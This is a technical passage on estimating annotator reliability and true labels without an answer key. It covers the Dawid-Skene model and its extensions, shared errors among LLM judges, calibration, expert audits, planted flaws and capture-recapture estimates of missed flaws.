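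The expectation step then calculates the chance that each item is flawed, given its labels. For item 1, labelled (1, 1, 0), the share of flawed items times the probability of these labels if the item is flawed is 3/7 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.121. The corresponding figure if the item is sound is 4/7 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.027. The chance that item 1 is flawed is therefore 0.121 / (0.121 + 0.027), or about 81%. For item 5, the two figures are 0.040 and 0.110, so the chance is about 27%.

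Items 3 and 5 both have one vote for "flawed" and two for "sound", but item 5 is more likely to be flawed because A flagged it, while C flagged item 3. A's flag multiplies the odds of a flaw by 0.75/0.4 ≈ 1.9, and C's by only 1.25. In the next round, B's estimated recall drops from 75% to 65% because items 1 and 2 no longer count as certainly flawed. The algorithm repeats until the estimates stop changing.

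Five items are enough to show the steps but far too few for real estimates. With three annotators and two labels, there are already seven unknowns, two for each annotator and one for the share of flawed items. Two annotators would not be enough, however many items they labelled, because there would be five unknowns and the frequencies of the four possible pairs of answers give only three independent values.

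The EM algorithm never lowers the likelihood, but it can get stuck at a local maximum. Swapping "flawed" and "sound" throughout the model also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the likelihood alone cannot determine which label is which. Starting from the majority vote usually resolves this ambiguity.

*Spectral Methods Meet EM* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a better starting point. The method splits the annotators into three groups and estimates the first confusion matrices from how often the groups' labels occur together. On simulated data where everyone labelled every item, one round from this start gave nearly final confusion matrices, while one round from the majority vote left an error about 46 times as large. After ten rounds, both starts reached the same result.

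In their tests on five real datasets, the Dawid-Skene model, started from the majority vote, made fewer errors than the majority vote alone. Even with 39 people labelling each of 108 bird images, the majority was wrong on 24% of the images, while the model was wrong on 11%. The error fell from 27% to 16% for the relevance of web search results, from 35% to 30% for the quality of documents, from 20% to 17% for dog breeds, and from 10.3% to 7.1% for the sentence pairs from Snow and colleagues' 2008 experiment.

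### Three annotators who miss most flaws

The model matters most for annotators like the one in the 1,000-answer example, who flags 30% of flawed answers and 1% of sound ones. Suppose three such annotators read the same 1,000 answers, 200 of which are flawed, and that their errors are independent. These are the expected results:

| Flags from the three annotators | Flawed answers | Sound answers | Chance of a flaw |
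|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 776 | 8% |
| One | 88 | 24 | 79% |
| Two | 38 | 0 | 99% |
| Three | 5 | 0 | nearly 100% |

If only one of three annotators flags an answer, a majority vote labels it sound, even though the chance of a flaw is 79%. The odds of a flaw start at 0.25. The flag multiplies them by 30 and each missing flag multiplies them by 0.71, so the final odds are 0.25 × 30 × 0.71 × 0.71 ≈ 3.8.

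Majority vote therefore has a recall of 22% and a precision of 99%. It gets 157 of the 1,000 labels wrong, more than the 148 from a single annotator. If one annotator's flag is enough, recall is 66%, precision is 85%, and 92 labels are wrong.

Adding more annotators makes majority vote even worse here. A majority of seven would catch only 13% of the flaws, because each annotator misses most of them. With seven annotators, the developer should require two flags instead of counting any flag, because the chance of a flaw is only 48% when just one annotator flags it. The two-flag rule has a recall of 67% and a precision of 99%. Compared with three annotators and the any-flag rule, this adds almost nothing to recall but removes nearly all the false flags.

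Based on these figures, money for a second opinion is better spent on the 932 answers that the first annotator didn't flag than on the 68 that they did. Having a second annotator check the 932 would uncover another 42 flaws and add about 8 false flags. Checking the 68 would help less, because even if the second annotator doesn't flag one of them, the chance that it has a flaw drops only from 88% to 84%.

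The model needs separate accuracy rates for flawed and sound answers. Each of the three annotators is right on 85% of all answers. A model that used only this figure would multiply the odds of a flaw by 5.8 for each flag and divide them by 5.8 for each missing flag. For an answer with one flag out of three, it would estimate a 4% chance of a flaw, while the separate rates give 79%.

The EM algorithm can estimate the correct rates from the flags alone, but majority vote is a poor starting point. At first, only the 43 answers with at least two flags count as flawed, and the annotators' recall on those answers appears to be 71%. Three more rounds lower the estimate only to 58%, and an answer with one flag still has an estimated 14% chance of being flawed, so a developer who stops there gets the same labels as majority vote. Reaching the true recall of 30% takes many more rounds. Starting instead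 by counting every answer with any flag as flawed, with smoothing, gives a first estimate of 44% and reaches 30% in fewer rounds.

All of this depends on the annotators missing different flaws.

### What the extensions add

In the Dawid-Skene model, all items with the same true label are equally hard. GLAD, which Whitehill and colleagues introduced in 2009, adds a number for how easy each item is. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula, in which a_j is the annotator's ability and b_i the item's ease:

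P(annotator j labels item i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a_j b_i))

In GLAD, an annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 55% of the time on one with an ease of 0.1. An error on a very hard item is therefore weak evidence that the annotator is careless.

Item response models do something similar, but they come from the design of exams. In the simplest version, the chance of a correct answer depends on the annotator's ability minus the item's difficulty:

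P(annotator j labels item i correctly) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability_j − difficulty_i)))

The formulas differ on the hardest items. In GLAD, anyone with positive ability is right at least half the time on any item. In an item response model, an annotator with an ability of 1 is right only 27% of the time on an item with a difficulty of 2. The item response model can therefore represent trick questions that most people get wrong, where a few able annotators may deserve more trust than the majority. Some versions add a number for how sharply an item separates able annotators from weak ones, and another for the chance of guessing correctly.

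Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, estimated the correct labels together with the annotators' abilities and the items' difficulties. They had the model start from the majority vote instead of an answer key. The ability estimates closely matched those they got using the true labels on five of six datasets, but the difficulty estimates matched less consistently.

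In GLAD and the basic item response models, an annotator's chance of being right does not depend on the true label, so for flags these models have the same weakness as a single accuracy figure. Wullschleger and colleagues therefore also tested versions with a separate ability for each true label and a matrix for the wrong answers.

A different extension, MACE (Hovy and colleagues, 2013), deals with spammers. In this model, an annotator either gives the true label or picks one without regard to the item, and the probability of each differs between annotators. The Dawid-Skene model can already ignore spammers, because if someone flags a tenth of answers whether or not they are flawed, their flags don't change the odds that an answer is flawed. But MACE needs fewer parameters. With ten categories, it needs only about ten for each annotator, while a confusion matrix has 90.

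In November 2026, Wullschleger and colleagues tested how well all these methods recover the true labels. The table gives F1 scores out of 100. The last column shows the simplest of their three item response models with a confusion matrix.

| Dataset | Labels per item | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE | Item response with confusion matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike animals | 5 | 81.2 | 84.3 | 82.4 | 82.3 | 84.6 |
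| Music genres | 4 | 69.4 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Film reviews | 6 | 88.9 | 91.5 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 91.7 |
| Sentence pairs | 10 | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.6 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Small photos (CIFAR10H) | 51 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Small photos (CIFAR10N) | 3 | 91.2 | 90.8 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 91.5 |

On four of the six datasets, using any of these models instead of majority vote matters more than which model is used. The gain is largest for music, where the average annotator was right 73% of the time and the majority only 70%. The majority probably did worse because some of the people who labelled the most tracks were among the less accurate.

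The differences between the models mostly make sense. Confusion matrices help with the look-alike animals, where people mix up particular pairs of species. They help less with music, where 44 annotators and ten genres require estimating almost 4,000 numbers from fewer than 3,000 labels. Ibrahim and colleagues give the general rule that the number of labels has to grow at least in proportion to the number of annotators times the square of the number of categories.

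Wullschleger and colleagues also took up to half of the annotators who labeled animals and replaced their labels with random ones. A few random annotators did little harm to any method, including majority vote. The models' advantage over majority vote grew as the number of random annotators increased. The Dawid-Skene model did better than the item response models when there were few of them, and worse when there were many.

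#### Training a classifier at the same time

All the methods so far use only the labels. In 2010, Raykar and colleagues proposed also using the items' content, by jointly training a classifier and estimating the annotators' reliability. This changes the algorithm only slightly. In the expectation step, the classifier's prediction for item i replaces the fixed share p_k. In the maximization step, the developer retrains the classifier on the probabilities q_i(k) and recounts the annotators' errors as before.

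The same votes can lead to different labels, depending on the classifier's estimate. One flag out of three multiplies the odds of a flaw by 15. If the classifier gives the answer a 2% chance of being flawed, the flag raises that to 23%. If the classifier starts from 50%, the result is 94%. The method can also work with a single label per item, since the classifier compares each annotator's labels with others' labels on similar items. But if the annotators share a blind spot, the classifier learns it too, and the model will then treat a rare correct flag in that area as a likely error.

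Many newer methods skip the expectation step and train a neural network directly on the raw labels. They pass the network's prediction through each annotator's confusion matrix to get the label expected from that annotator, then compare it with the label the annotator actually gave.

Results in practice are mixed. In tests by Wullschleger and colleagues on the look-alike animals, a classifier trained on majority-vote labels had an F1 of 79.8 on new images, compared with 81.9 for one trained on Dawid-Skene labels and 90.9 for one trained on the true labels. Crowd Layer, which learns the confusion matrices during training, scored 70.8. On film reviews, Crowd Layer scored 70.5 and majority vote 68.8. AnnotMix, which also blends pairs of items and their labels during training, performed best overall, but its confidence matched its accuracy poorly. The researchers did not tune the settings of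 any method, and doing so could change the ranking.

### How fast the estimates improve

For more than thirty years, the Dawid-Skene algorithm worked well in practice without a proof that it should. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, supplied one for two labels and annotators who each have a single accuracy p_j, whatever the true label. They start the algorithm with a special estimate and keep every accuracy slightly away from 0 and 1, because an estimate that reaches either value can never leave it. If n annotators label every item, and both n and the number of items are large enough, then with high probability

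share of wrong labels ≤ exp(−n v / 2), where v is the average of (2p_j − 1)²

Each additional annotator of the same quality therefore reduces the bound by a constant factor, and Gao and Zhou proved that no other method can improve on this exponential decline by more than a constant in the exponent. Because the exponent depends on the square of the annotators' margin over 50% accuracy, it takes many more weak annotators to get the same reduction. Halving the bound takes about two more annotators if they are right 90% of the time, nine at 70%, and 35 at 60%.

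The formula describes how fast errors disappear as a crowd gets large, but it is too loose to predict the results of a small one. For five annotators who are each right 70% of the time, it gives an upper bound of 67% wrong labels, while a simple majority vote gets 16% wrong.

Zhang and colleagues extended the theory to full confusion matrices and any number of categories. The algorithm gets every label right with high probability if it uses their starting point and has enough annotators and items. The number of annotators needed depends on how differently annotators respond to the two categories that are hardest to tell apart, and a few experts among many guessers can be enough.

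They also showed how precisely the algorithm can estimate an annotator's behaviour for a given true label. The precision depends on how many items with that true label the annotator has seen, so the total number of items can be misleading when flaws are rare. If 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed, an estimate of 30% recall has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, even if the developer knows all the true labels. The standard error rises to about 10 points if only 20 are flawed.

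Neither proof covers the three annotators who miss 70% of flaws. Gao and Zhou require each annotator to be equally accurate on flawed and sound answers. Zhang and colleagues require annotators to give the correct label more often, on average, than any particular wrong one, but these annotators leave most flawed answers unflagged. Zhang and colleagues use this condition mainly to match each estimated group of items to a label. With flags, the developer can do that by calling the group with the higher flag rate "flawed". The theory is therefore encouraging for such annotators, though it doesn't guarantee good results.

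### When majority vote still wins

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* recommends the Dawid-Skene model for annotators who have different error patterns. If the annotators are about equally good and both labels are common, the correct weights are nearly equal, so the model has no advantage over a majority vote. It also has little advantage when every item has dozens of labels from mostly reliable people, as with the 51 labels per photo in CIFAR10H.

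Majority vote can beat the Dawid-Skene model when each annotator has labelled too few items. In the tests on six datasets, this happened only on CIFAR10N, by 91.2 to 90.8. The model probably did worse because it had to estimate 90 numbers for each of the 747 annotators, who labelled about 200 photos each on average, and a richer model fits the noise when data is scarce. The simplest item response model with confusion matrices, which pulls unusual estimates back towards typical values, did slightly better than majority vote on the same labels.

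Annotators being good at different things is a more serious problem. Suppose two thirds of the items are prose and one third are algebra. Three annotators are right on 80% of the prose and guess on the algebra, and three others do the reverse. Overall, the first three are right 70% of the time and the others 60%, so weighting votes by overall accuracy makes each prose expert's vote count about twice as much as each algebra expert's. Compared with a majority vote that breaks ties at random, this weighting raises accuracy on prose from 77% to 86% but lowers it on algebra from 77% to 69%. Total accuracy rises, so the loss on algebra is easy to overlook.

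Gao and Zhou analysed a case of this kind with many annotators and items, in which majority vote's error rate falls exponentially with the number of annotators but the Dawid-Skene algorithm's does not. A developer who knows the types in advance can avoid the problem by fitting a separate model to each one.

They also give the opposite case, a few experts among many people who guess. If ten of 100 annotators are always right and the other 90 guess at random between two labels, the majority vote is wrong on about 15% of items. The Dawid-Skene model can identify the ten experts because they always agree with one another.

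Annotators who agree with one another are not always accurate. In *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?*, Berti-Equille (2026) combined the answers of 13 language-model agents to multiple-choice questions. The largest group, six agents built on the same model, was the least accurate. The Dawid-Skene model treated their agreement as evidence of reliability and was right on 50.0% of the questions, compared with 62.4% for majority vote. On simulated annotators with independent errors, the same Dawid-Skene program was right 99.2% of the time and majority vote 97.8%.

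## Checking reliability without an answer key

The Dawid-Skene model can rate annotators as skilled because they make the same errors, as it did with the six agents built on the same AI model. Berti-Equille could see this because the questions had known answers. A developer without an answer key has to know what can be inferred about annotators from their labels alone and what requires an outside check.

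### What labels alone can reveal

Suppose 200 of 1,000 answers are flawed, and two annotators independently flag 30% of the flawed answers and 1% of the sound ones. On average, they both flag 18 answers, each flags another 50 alone, and 882 have no flag. A developer who sees only these counts can't work out how many answers are flawed or how reliable the annotators are, because other explanations fit the counts exactly. The table gives three of them. The last column adds a third annotator just like the other two.

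| Flawed answers | Recall | Sound answers flagged | Precision | Answers flagged by all three annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 4.1% | 42% | 9.5 |
| 200 | 30% | 1% | 88% | 5.4 |
| 256 | 27% | 0% | 100% | 4.8 |

Labelling a million more answers would not help, because two annotators still leave five unknowns and only three frequencies that are free to vary.

Adding categories widens the gap between the number of unknowns and the number of label frequencies available to estimate them. Al Mujahid, Chatterjee and Imran (2026), in *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories*, had two language models sort about 35,000 code comments that mention AI tools, and combined the labels with the Dawid-Skene model. One of their two classifications has six categories, which means 65 unknowns and 35 free frequencies. Many sets of confusion matrices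 then fit the labels equally well, and which one the algorithm returns depends on where it starts. When the two models disagree about a comment, their labels alone can't establish which is right. Resolving such disagreements takes labels like the ones two people had assigned by hand to 500 comments.

With three annotators and two labels, there are seven unknowns and seven free frequencies. To see how the third annotator helps, let p be the share of flawed answers, r_j annotator j's recall, and f_j the share of sound answers that j flags. If annotators 1 and 2 flagged answers without looking at them, they would sometimes flag the same one by chance. Annotators whose errors are independent once the true label is given will do so more often than that, and the excess is

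c₁₂ = p(1 − p)(r₁ − f₁)(r₂ − f₂)

The third annotator adds c₁₃ and c₂₃, which the developer can combine:

c₁₂ × c₁₃ / c₂₃ = p(1 − p)(r₁ − f₁)²

The right-hand side no longer involves annotators 2 and 3. The same calculation works for each of them, and the number of answers that all three flag then determines p.

The developer still needs a lot of data to tell the table's last two rows apart. The expected counts are 5.4 and 4.8 triple flags in a batch of 1,000 answers, but the actual count varies by about 2 through chance alone.

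All three annotators also have to flag flawed and sound answers at different rates. If one of them doesn't, r − f is zero for that annotator, two of the three excesses are zero, and the developer has useful labels from only two annotators. Something like this may have happened in Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), *IFRS Compliance Verification*. Three language models judged whether passages from company accounts comply with an accounting rule, fail to comply, or have nothing to do with it. Human analysts then labelled 8,837 cases on which the models disagreed. On those cases the Dawid-Skene model had an F1 of 67.1, the same as majority vote and below the 71.3 of the best single language model.

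Akasukpe and colleagues attribute the tie to having too many parameters for three annotators, but three annotators and three labels give only 20 unknowns for 26 free frequencies. A more likely cause is that one of the models, GPT-4.1, answered "not complied" on 95.5% of these cases, so its labels carried almost no information about them.

Even with plenty of data and three good annotators, the labels don't determine whether r₁ − f₁ is positive or negative, because the formula squares it. If 800 of the 1,000 answers were flawed, and the annotators flagged 1% of the flawed ones and 30% of the sound ones, they would produce the same labels as before. The Dawid-Skene algorithm usually avoids this label swapping by starting from the majority vote.

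To rule out the swapped version, the developer has to assume that annotators are better than chance, meaning more likely to flag a flawed answer than a sound one. They don't have to catch most flaws. Flagging 30% of flawed answers and 1% of sound ones is enough. The developer only needs to be sure of one annotator, because the signs of the excesses show which of the others are also better than chance. The assumption can still fail when the right answer looks wrong to most people, as with a surprising result in probability. Every estimate would then be reversed, and the developer couldn't detect this from the labels.

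### When everyone misses the same flaws

The formulas also assume that the annotators' errors are independent. Suppose three annotators all catch only the same 60 of the 200 flaws and never flag a sound answer. Because they agree perfectly, the Dawid-Skene model fits their labels best when 60 answers are flawed and every annotator catches all of them. It therefore estimates recall at 100% when the true figure is 30%. Adding a hundred annotators who miss the same flaws would not correct this estimate.

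Perfect agreement might make a developer suspicious, but a partly shared blind spot is harder to notice because the annotators still often disagree, as real annotators do. Suppose 100 of the 200 flaws are ordinary mistakes and 100 are algebra mistakes. Each annotator independently catches 60% of the ordinary mistakes and flags 1% of everything else, including the algebra mistakes. Each therefore catches about 60 ordinary mistakes and one algebra mistake, so true recall is about 30%.

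Given enough data, the Dawid-Skene model will estimate that 100 answers are flawed and that recall is 60%. These estimates fit the labels perfectly because annotators label answers with algebra mistakes exactly as they label sound answers. With a fourth annotator, the label combinations have 15 free frequencies and the model has nine unknowns, which leaves six frequencies for the developer to check against the model's predictions. This check can reveal that two annotators copy from each other, but it can't reveal the algebra mistakes because the model still predicts every frequency correctly.

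The model recovers whatever the annotators' judgements have in common. If they all react to the same ordinary mistakes, those mistakes become its definition of a flaw.

### How often annotators share errors

Nearly all the volunteers who outlined objects in murky photographs missed the same ones, and OpenAI found signs of similar shared oversights in ChatGPT's training data. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) examined answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". A second contractor, working without help, rated only 6% of such answers poor. The researchers also ran CriticGPT, a model trained to write critiques, on many of these answers. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside CriticGPT's critique, and in 24% of these cases they found a problem that substantially lowered the rating.

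The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised, and a critique can also convince a reader that there is a problem when there isn't. Still, a second person of the same kind seems to miss many of the flaws that the first person missed.

Researchers have measured shared errors more precisely for language models that act as judges. In their survey of errors in automatic checkers, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that nine such judges provide about as much information as two independent judges. The figure comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven model families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people.

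The number of effective votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as this panel's. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, compared with a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same quality. The Dawid-Skene model was right on 70.7%. On three other datasets, its accuracy was within a percentage point of majority vote's and sometimes higher.

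Ambiguity can't fully explain these results, even if many of the sentence pairs are ambiguous and the judges read them differently from the people rather than making a mistake. On the 179 items where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel still had only 2.7 effective votes. It had 2.0 on a separate test in which judges picked the better of two answers and the correct choice was known.

Kohli estimates that ten human labels are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. That makes people look much more independent than models, but the estimate treats annotators as interchangeable and compares their labels with the majority label from the same 100 people. If most of them make the same mistake on an item, that mistake becomes the reference answer, so the estimate leaves out the worst kind of shared error.

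More accurate judges are not necessarily more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested panels of AI judges that chose the better of two answers. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Together they were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, even though they came from three different companies.

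Strong and weak models shared few errors (average correlation 0.07). Adding five weak judges to a panel of six strong ones doubled the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three strong judges from different companies did better on their own, at 93.3%. On a second dataset, about the safety of answers, the mixed panel was more accurate, at 71.3% against 68.0%. A developer can use the number of effective votes to decide how much to discount agreement, but not to predict which panel will be most accurate.

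The average correlation between judges can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues show that when only some of the judges share a weakness, the measured correlation can fall while the majority vote becomes less reliable. They recommend using a small set of items with trusted labels to find out how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share.

### How far to trust the combined probabilities

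The Dawid-Skene model estimates the probability that each label is correct, and a developer may want to keep only the labels above, say, 95%. This works if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the labels given a probability of 80% are correct.

Singer, Arab and colleagues tested whether aggregation methods' confidence matches their accuracy, using 39 datasets labelled by people, in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (October 2026). They grouped each dataset's items by confidence, measured the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averaged the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily. The average calibration error was 12.0 percentage points for majority vote, using vote share as the probability, and 13.6 for the Dawid-Skene model. Majority vote was underconfident, while the Dawid-Skene model was overconfident.

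Vote shares underestimate the probability that the majority is right. Suppose two labels are equally common, and five annotators who are each right 70% of the time split four to one. The vote share is 80%, but the odds that the majority is right are (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, a probability of 93%. About 70% of a very large crowd of such annotators would vote for the right label on every item, so the vote share would stay near 70% while the majority was almost always right. Singer and colleagues prove that vote shares become calibrated in large crowds only if the annotators are almost never wrong.

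The best possible weighted vote is provably perfectly calibrated if the annotators' errors are independent and their error rates are known. The Dawid-Skene model has to estimate those rates, and it multiplies the evidence from each annotator as if their errors were independent. If three annotators who are right 70% of the time always copy one another, their shared label is also right 70% of the time, but multiplying the odds gives 93%. The model may even estimate their error rates as zero because they always agree.

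One of the 39 datasets consists of the 800 sentence pairs from Snow and colleagues' 2008 experiment. With the original human labels, the calibration error was 16.9 points for majority vote and 6.8 for the Dawid-Skene model. When eleven language models labelled the same pairs, majority vote had the lower error, at about 2 points compared with 9 for Dawid-Skene. The models probably make many of the same mistakes, so a large majority among them is weaker evidence than the same majority among people, and the raw vote share happens to be about right as an estimate of how likely the label is to be correct.

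Singer and colleagues propose a two-step correction. The developer first averages a method's probabilities with those from majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model, so that overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel. The developer then applies temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. With T = 2, for example, a probability of 99% becomes 91%. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of items with known true labels.

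On the datasets labelled by people, this cut the average error of majority vote from 12.0 to 8.5 points, compared with 10.6 for temperature scaling alone. The averaging step did not help the Dawid-Skene model, whose error fell from 13.6 to 5.9 points with temperature scaling alone but only to 7.2 with the full correction.

Temperature scaling cannot reveal an algebra mistake that every annotator missed. With two labels, it changes how close the probabilities are to 0 or 1 but not the order of the items, so the missed mistake stays among the correct answers that nobody flagged. The method also needs some true labels, so a developer who wants trustworthy probabilities still has to audit the labels.

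### Asking an expert to label a sample

The most direct audit is for an expert to label a random sample. The sample must include items where the annotators agree, because that is where shared errors are. In the accounting study, the analysts labelled only cases where the three models disagreed, so no person checked the 11,161 unanimous cases. Akasukpe and colleagues acknowledge that a score on those cases measures agreement with the models, not accuracy.

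An expert could check all 68 flags that the single annotator made among 1,000 answers, along with 100 of the 932 unflagged answers. Suppose the expert confirms 60 flags and finds flaws in 15 of the 100. If 15% of all the unflagged answers are flawed, the annotator missed about 140 flaws and has a recall of 30%.

A sample of 100 leaves a good deal of uncertainty, which the developer can express with a confidence interval. One that works well for small samples is the Wilson interval. If a share q of the n sampled items is flawed, the 95% interval, with z = 1.96, is

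(q + z²/2n ± z√(q(1 − q)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here, between 9% and 23% of the unflagged answers may have flaws. The annotator may have missed 87 to 217 flaws, which puts recall between 22% and 41%. If the expert checked 400 unflagged answers and found 60 flaws, the range for recall would narrow to between 25% and 35%.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used this interval to check a collection of software bugs that they had assembled mostly automatically. They examined 40 bugs and found that 37 were real and detectable by a reviewer, which is 92.5%, with an interval from 80.1% to 97.4%. Forty bugs were enough to show that most of the collection was sound, but too few to tell whether 3% or 20% of it was wrong.

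Random samples work poorly when flaws are rare. In the batch from a better model, only 20 answers are flawed, and the annotator flags 6 of them. The other 14 are among 984 unflagged answers. An expert who checks 100 of those has a 22% chance of finding no flaws. If the expert finds none, the developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged answers are flawed, which allows for up to 29 missed flaws and a recall as low as 17%.

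The expert may be wrong too. In the accounting study, three junior analysts labelled the same 161 difficult cases and were unanimous on only 81. If an expert overlooks flaws in the sample, the estimate of recall will be too high.

Experts have also relabelled ordinary production data, with results much like those of the annotator with 68 flags. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, May 2026) describes a project at the language-learning company Duolingo, where annotators tag short sentences with what they reveal about the speaker, such as "adult" for "My wife is smart". After the company clarified its guidelines, experts retagged thousands of sentences in eleven languages. Measured against the new tags, the original ones had a precision above 0.9 for eight of the nine attributes. Recall was often around 0.5 and exceeded 0.8 only for "male" and "female".

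The original annotators had been working through more than 10,000 items, and some of their misses were plain oversights, such as an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!" that lacked the tag "vegetarian". But they were language experts, so the result is weak evidence of how untrained people would do. The low recall is also partly due to the method, because Gao and colleagues chose mostly sentences on which a language model had disagreed with the original tags, and relabelled them under clarified guidelines that changed what counts as correct. Even so, people who read thousands of items for rare features, trained or not, seem much more likely to overlook one than to see one that isn't there.

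An audit also goes out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a model checked answers without a reference solution, and its recall fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the answers became stronger. A developer who replaces the model under review should measure the annotators' recall again.

### Planting known flaws

A developer can plant known flaws to measure recall without searching for the flaws annotators missed. If annotators catch 15 of 50 planted flaws, their recall on flaws of that kind is about 30%, with a Wilson interval from 19% to 44%. The developer can plant as many flaws as the estimate requires, so the method works even when such flaws are rare.

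This method can misestimate recall because planted flaws may differ from natural ones. The annotator from the earlier example catches every wrong date and broken sentence but no algebra mistakes. Algebra mistakes make up 70% of the natural flaws, so the annotator's true recall is 30%. Measured recall will be 100% if the developer plants only wrong dates, and 50% if half the planted flaws are algebra mistakes. Reporting recall separately for each type of flaw helps, but calculating overall recall from those figures requires knowing how common each type is, including the types that nobody has noticed.

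Planting good flaws takes a lot of work, as the 2024 CriticGPT study shows. McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a review, and checked that a language model missed it in at least one of three attempts. The researchers also trained small models to tell altered from unaltered code. These models did poorly, so the edits had not left obvious traces.

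Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the altered code. They could run the code and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece. Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues say the most important reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews. They add that the contractors sometimes lacked specialist knowledge (of a particular software library, for example) and that some of the bugs were very hard to find.

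The models also reported more nonexistent bugs and made more trivial complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's critique made fewer such errors than the model alone, and their reviews were much more thorough than those of contractors without help.

These planted bugs were harder to spot and more severe than the natural bugs in the study. But the natural bugs included only those a contractor had already caught during ordinary work, so recall measured on them would be too high. The planted bugs' difficulty therefore doesn't make the contractors' results unfairly low.

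For *FLAWS* (2025), Xi, Rao and colleagues used two language models to plant errors in machine-learning papers, with each error invalidating a central claim. After the researchers removed edits that were trivial or easy to spot, 713 errors remained. They chose papers that had passed peer review to reduce the risk of marking a checker wrong for finding a genuine flaw instead of the planted one. In late 2025, the best of five models included the planted error among its top ten guesses in 39.1% of cases, and among its top three in 19.2%.

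More recent tests use real bugs that people eventually found. Yang and colleagues collected 1,000 code changes from public projects. On these changes, the best model as of July 2026, Claude Opus 5, identified the known bug in its first five comments 71.9% of the time, up from 47.7% for the earlier Opus 4.6 in February. Scores were up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, where reviewers more often need to know how the rest of the project works. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026), a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, found 81.5% of known security flaws and reported an average of 8.4 findings per review.

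Recall on known flaws depends on which flaws people happened to find and on whether everyone agrees they are flaws. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) points out that when a specification leaves the right value open, measured recall reflects the test as much as the reviewer. Likewise, if the instructions don't define a correct answer, an annotator may have a good reason not to flag a planted flaw.

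### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Biologists count fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them, and looking at how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, also works for flaws. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 flaws and another finds 24, with 12 in common. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30 flaws, or 40%. If the second reviewer has the same recall on all the other flaws, the 24 are 40% of the total:

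total = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

The two reviewers found 42 different flaws between them, and about 18 remain undiscovered. The first reviewer's recall is 50% and the second's is 40%. With counts this small, the standard error of the total is about 9, so the true total could be anywhere from the 42 already found to about 79.

Two annotators are enough here, unlike for the Dawid-Skene model, because someone has confirmed each flaw. Confirmation removes the false flags, leaving three unknowns (the total number of flaws and each reviewer's recall) and three counts (flaws found by both reviewers, by only the first, and by only the second). If the flaws were not confirmed and each reviewer also reported five false flags, none of them matching, the estimate would rise to 35 × 29 / 12, or about 85.

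The estimate is too low when neither reviewer can detect some of the flaws. If the answers contain another 140 algebra mistakes and neither reviewer can follow algebra, all three counts and the estimate of 60 stay the same, although there are now 200 flaws. Nothing looks wrong, because the confirmed flaws are real and the arithmetic is correct. The estimate is also too low, to a lesser degree, when both reviewers tend to find the easy flaws, because their findings overlap more than those of independent reviewers would.

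The bugs collected by Yang and colleagues show how large this error can be. Human reviewers caught 500 of the 1,000 bugs before the code became part of the project, and people discovered the other 500 later. Claude Opus 5 found 398 (79.6%) of the bugs that the reviewers had caught and 321 (64.2%) of those they had missed, so the bugs that were hard for people were also somewhat harder for the model. From the model's 719 bugs, the reviewers' 500 and the 398 that both found, capture-recapture would estimate a total of 500 × 719 / 398, or about 903, when at least 1,000 exist.

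The 10% underestimate is small, but the researchers fixed the split at 500 and 500, and the 1,000 bugs include only those somebody eventually noticed. Bugs that neither people nor models can detect are missing from both the true total and the estimate.

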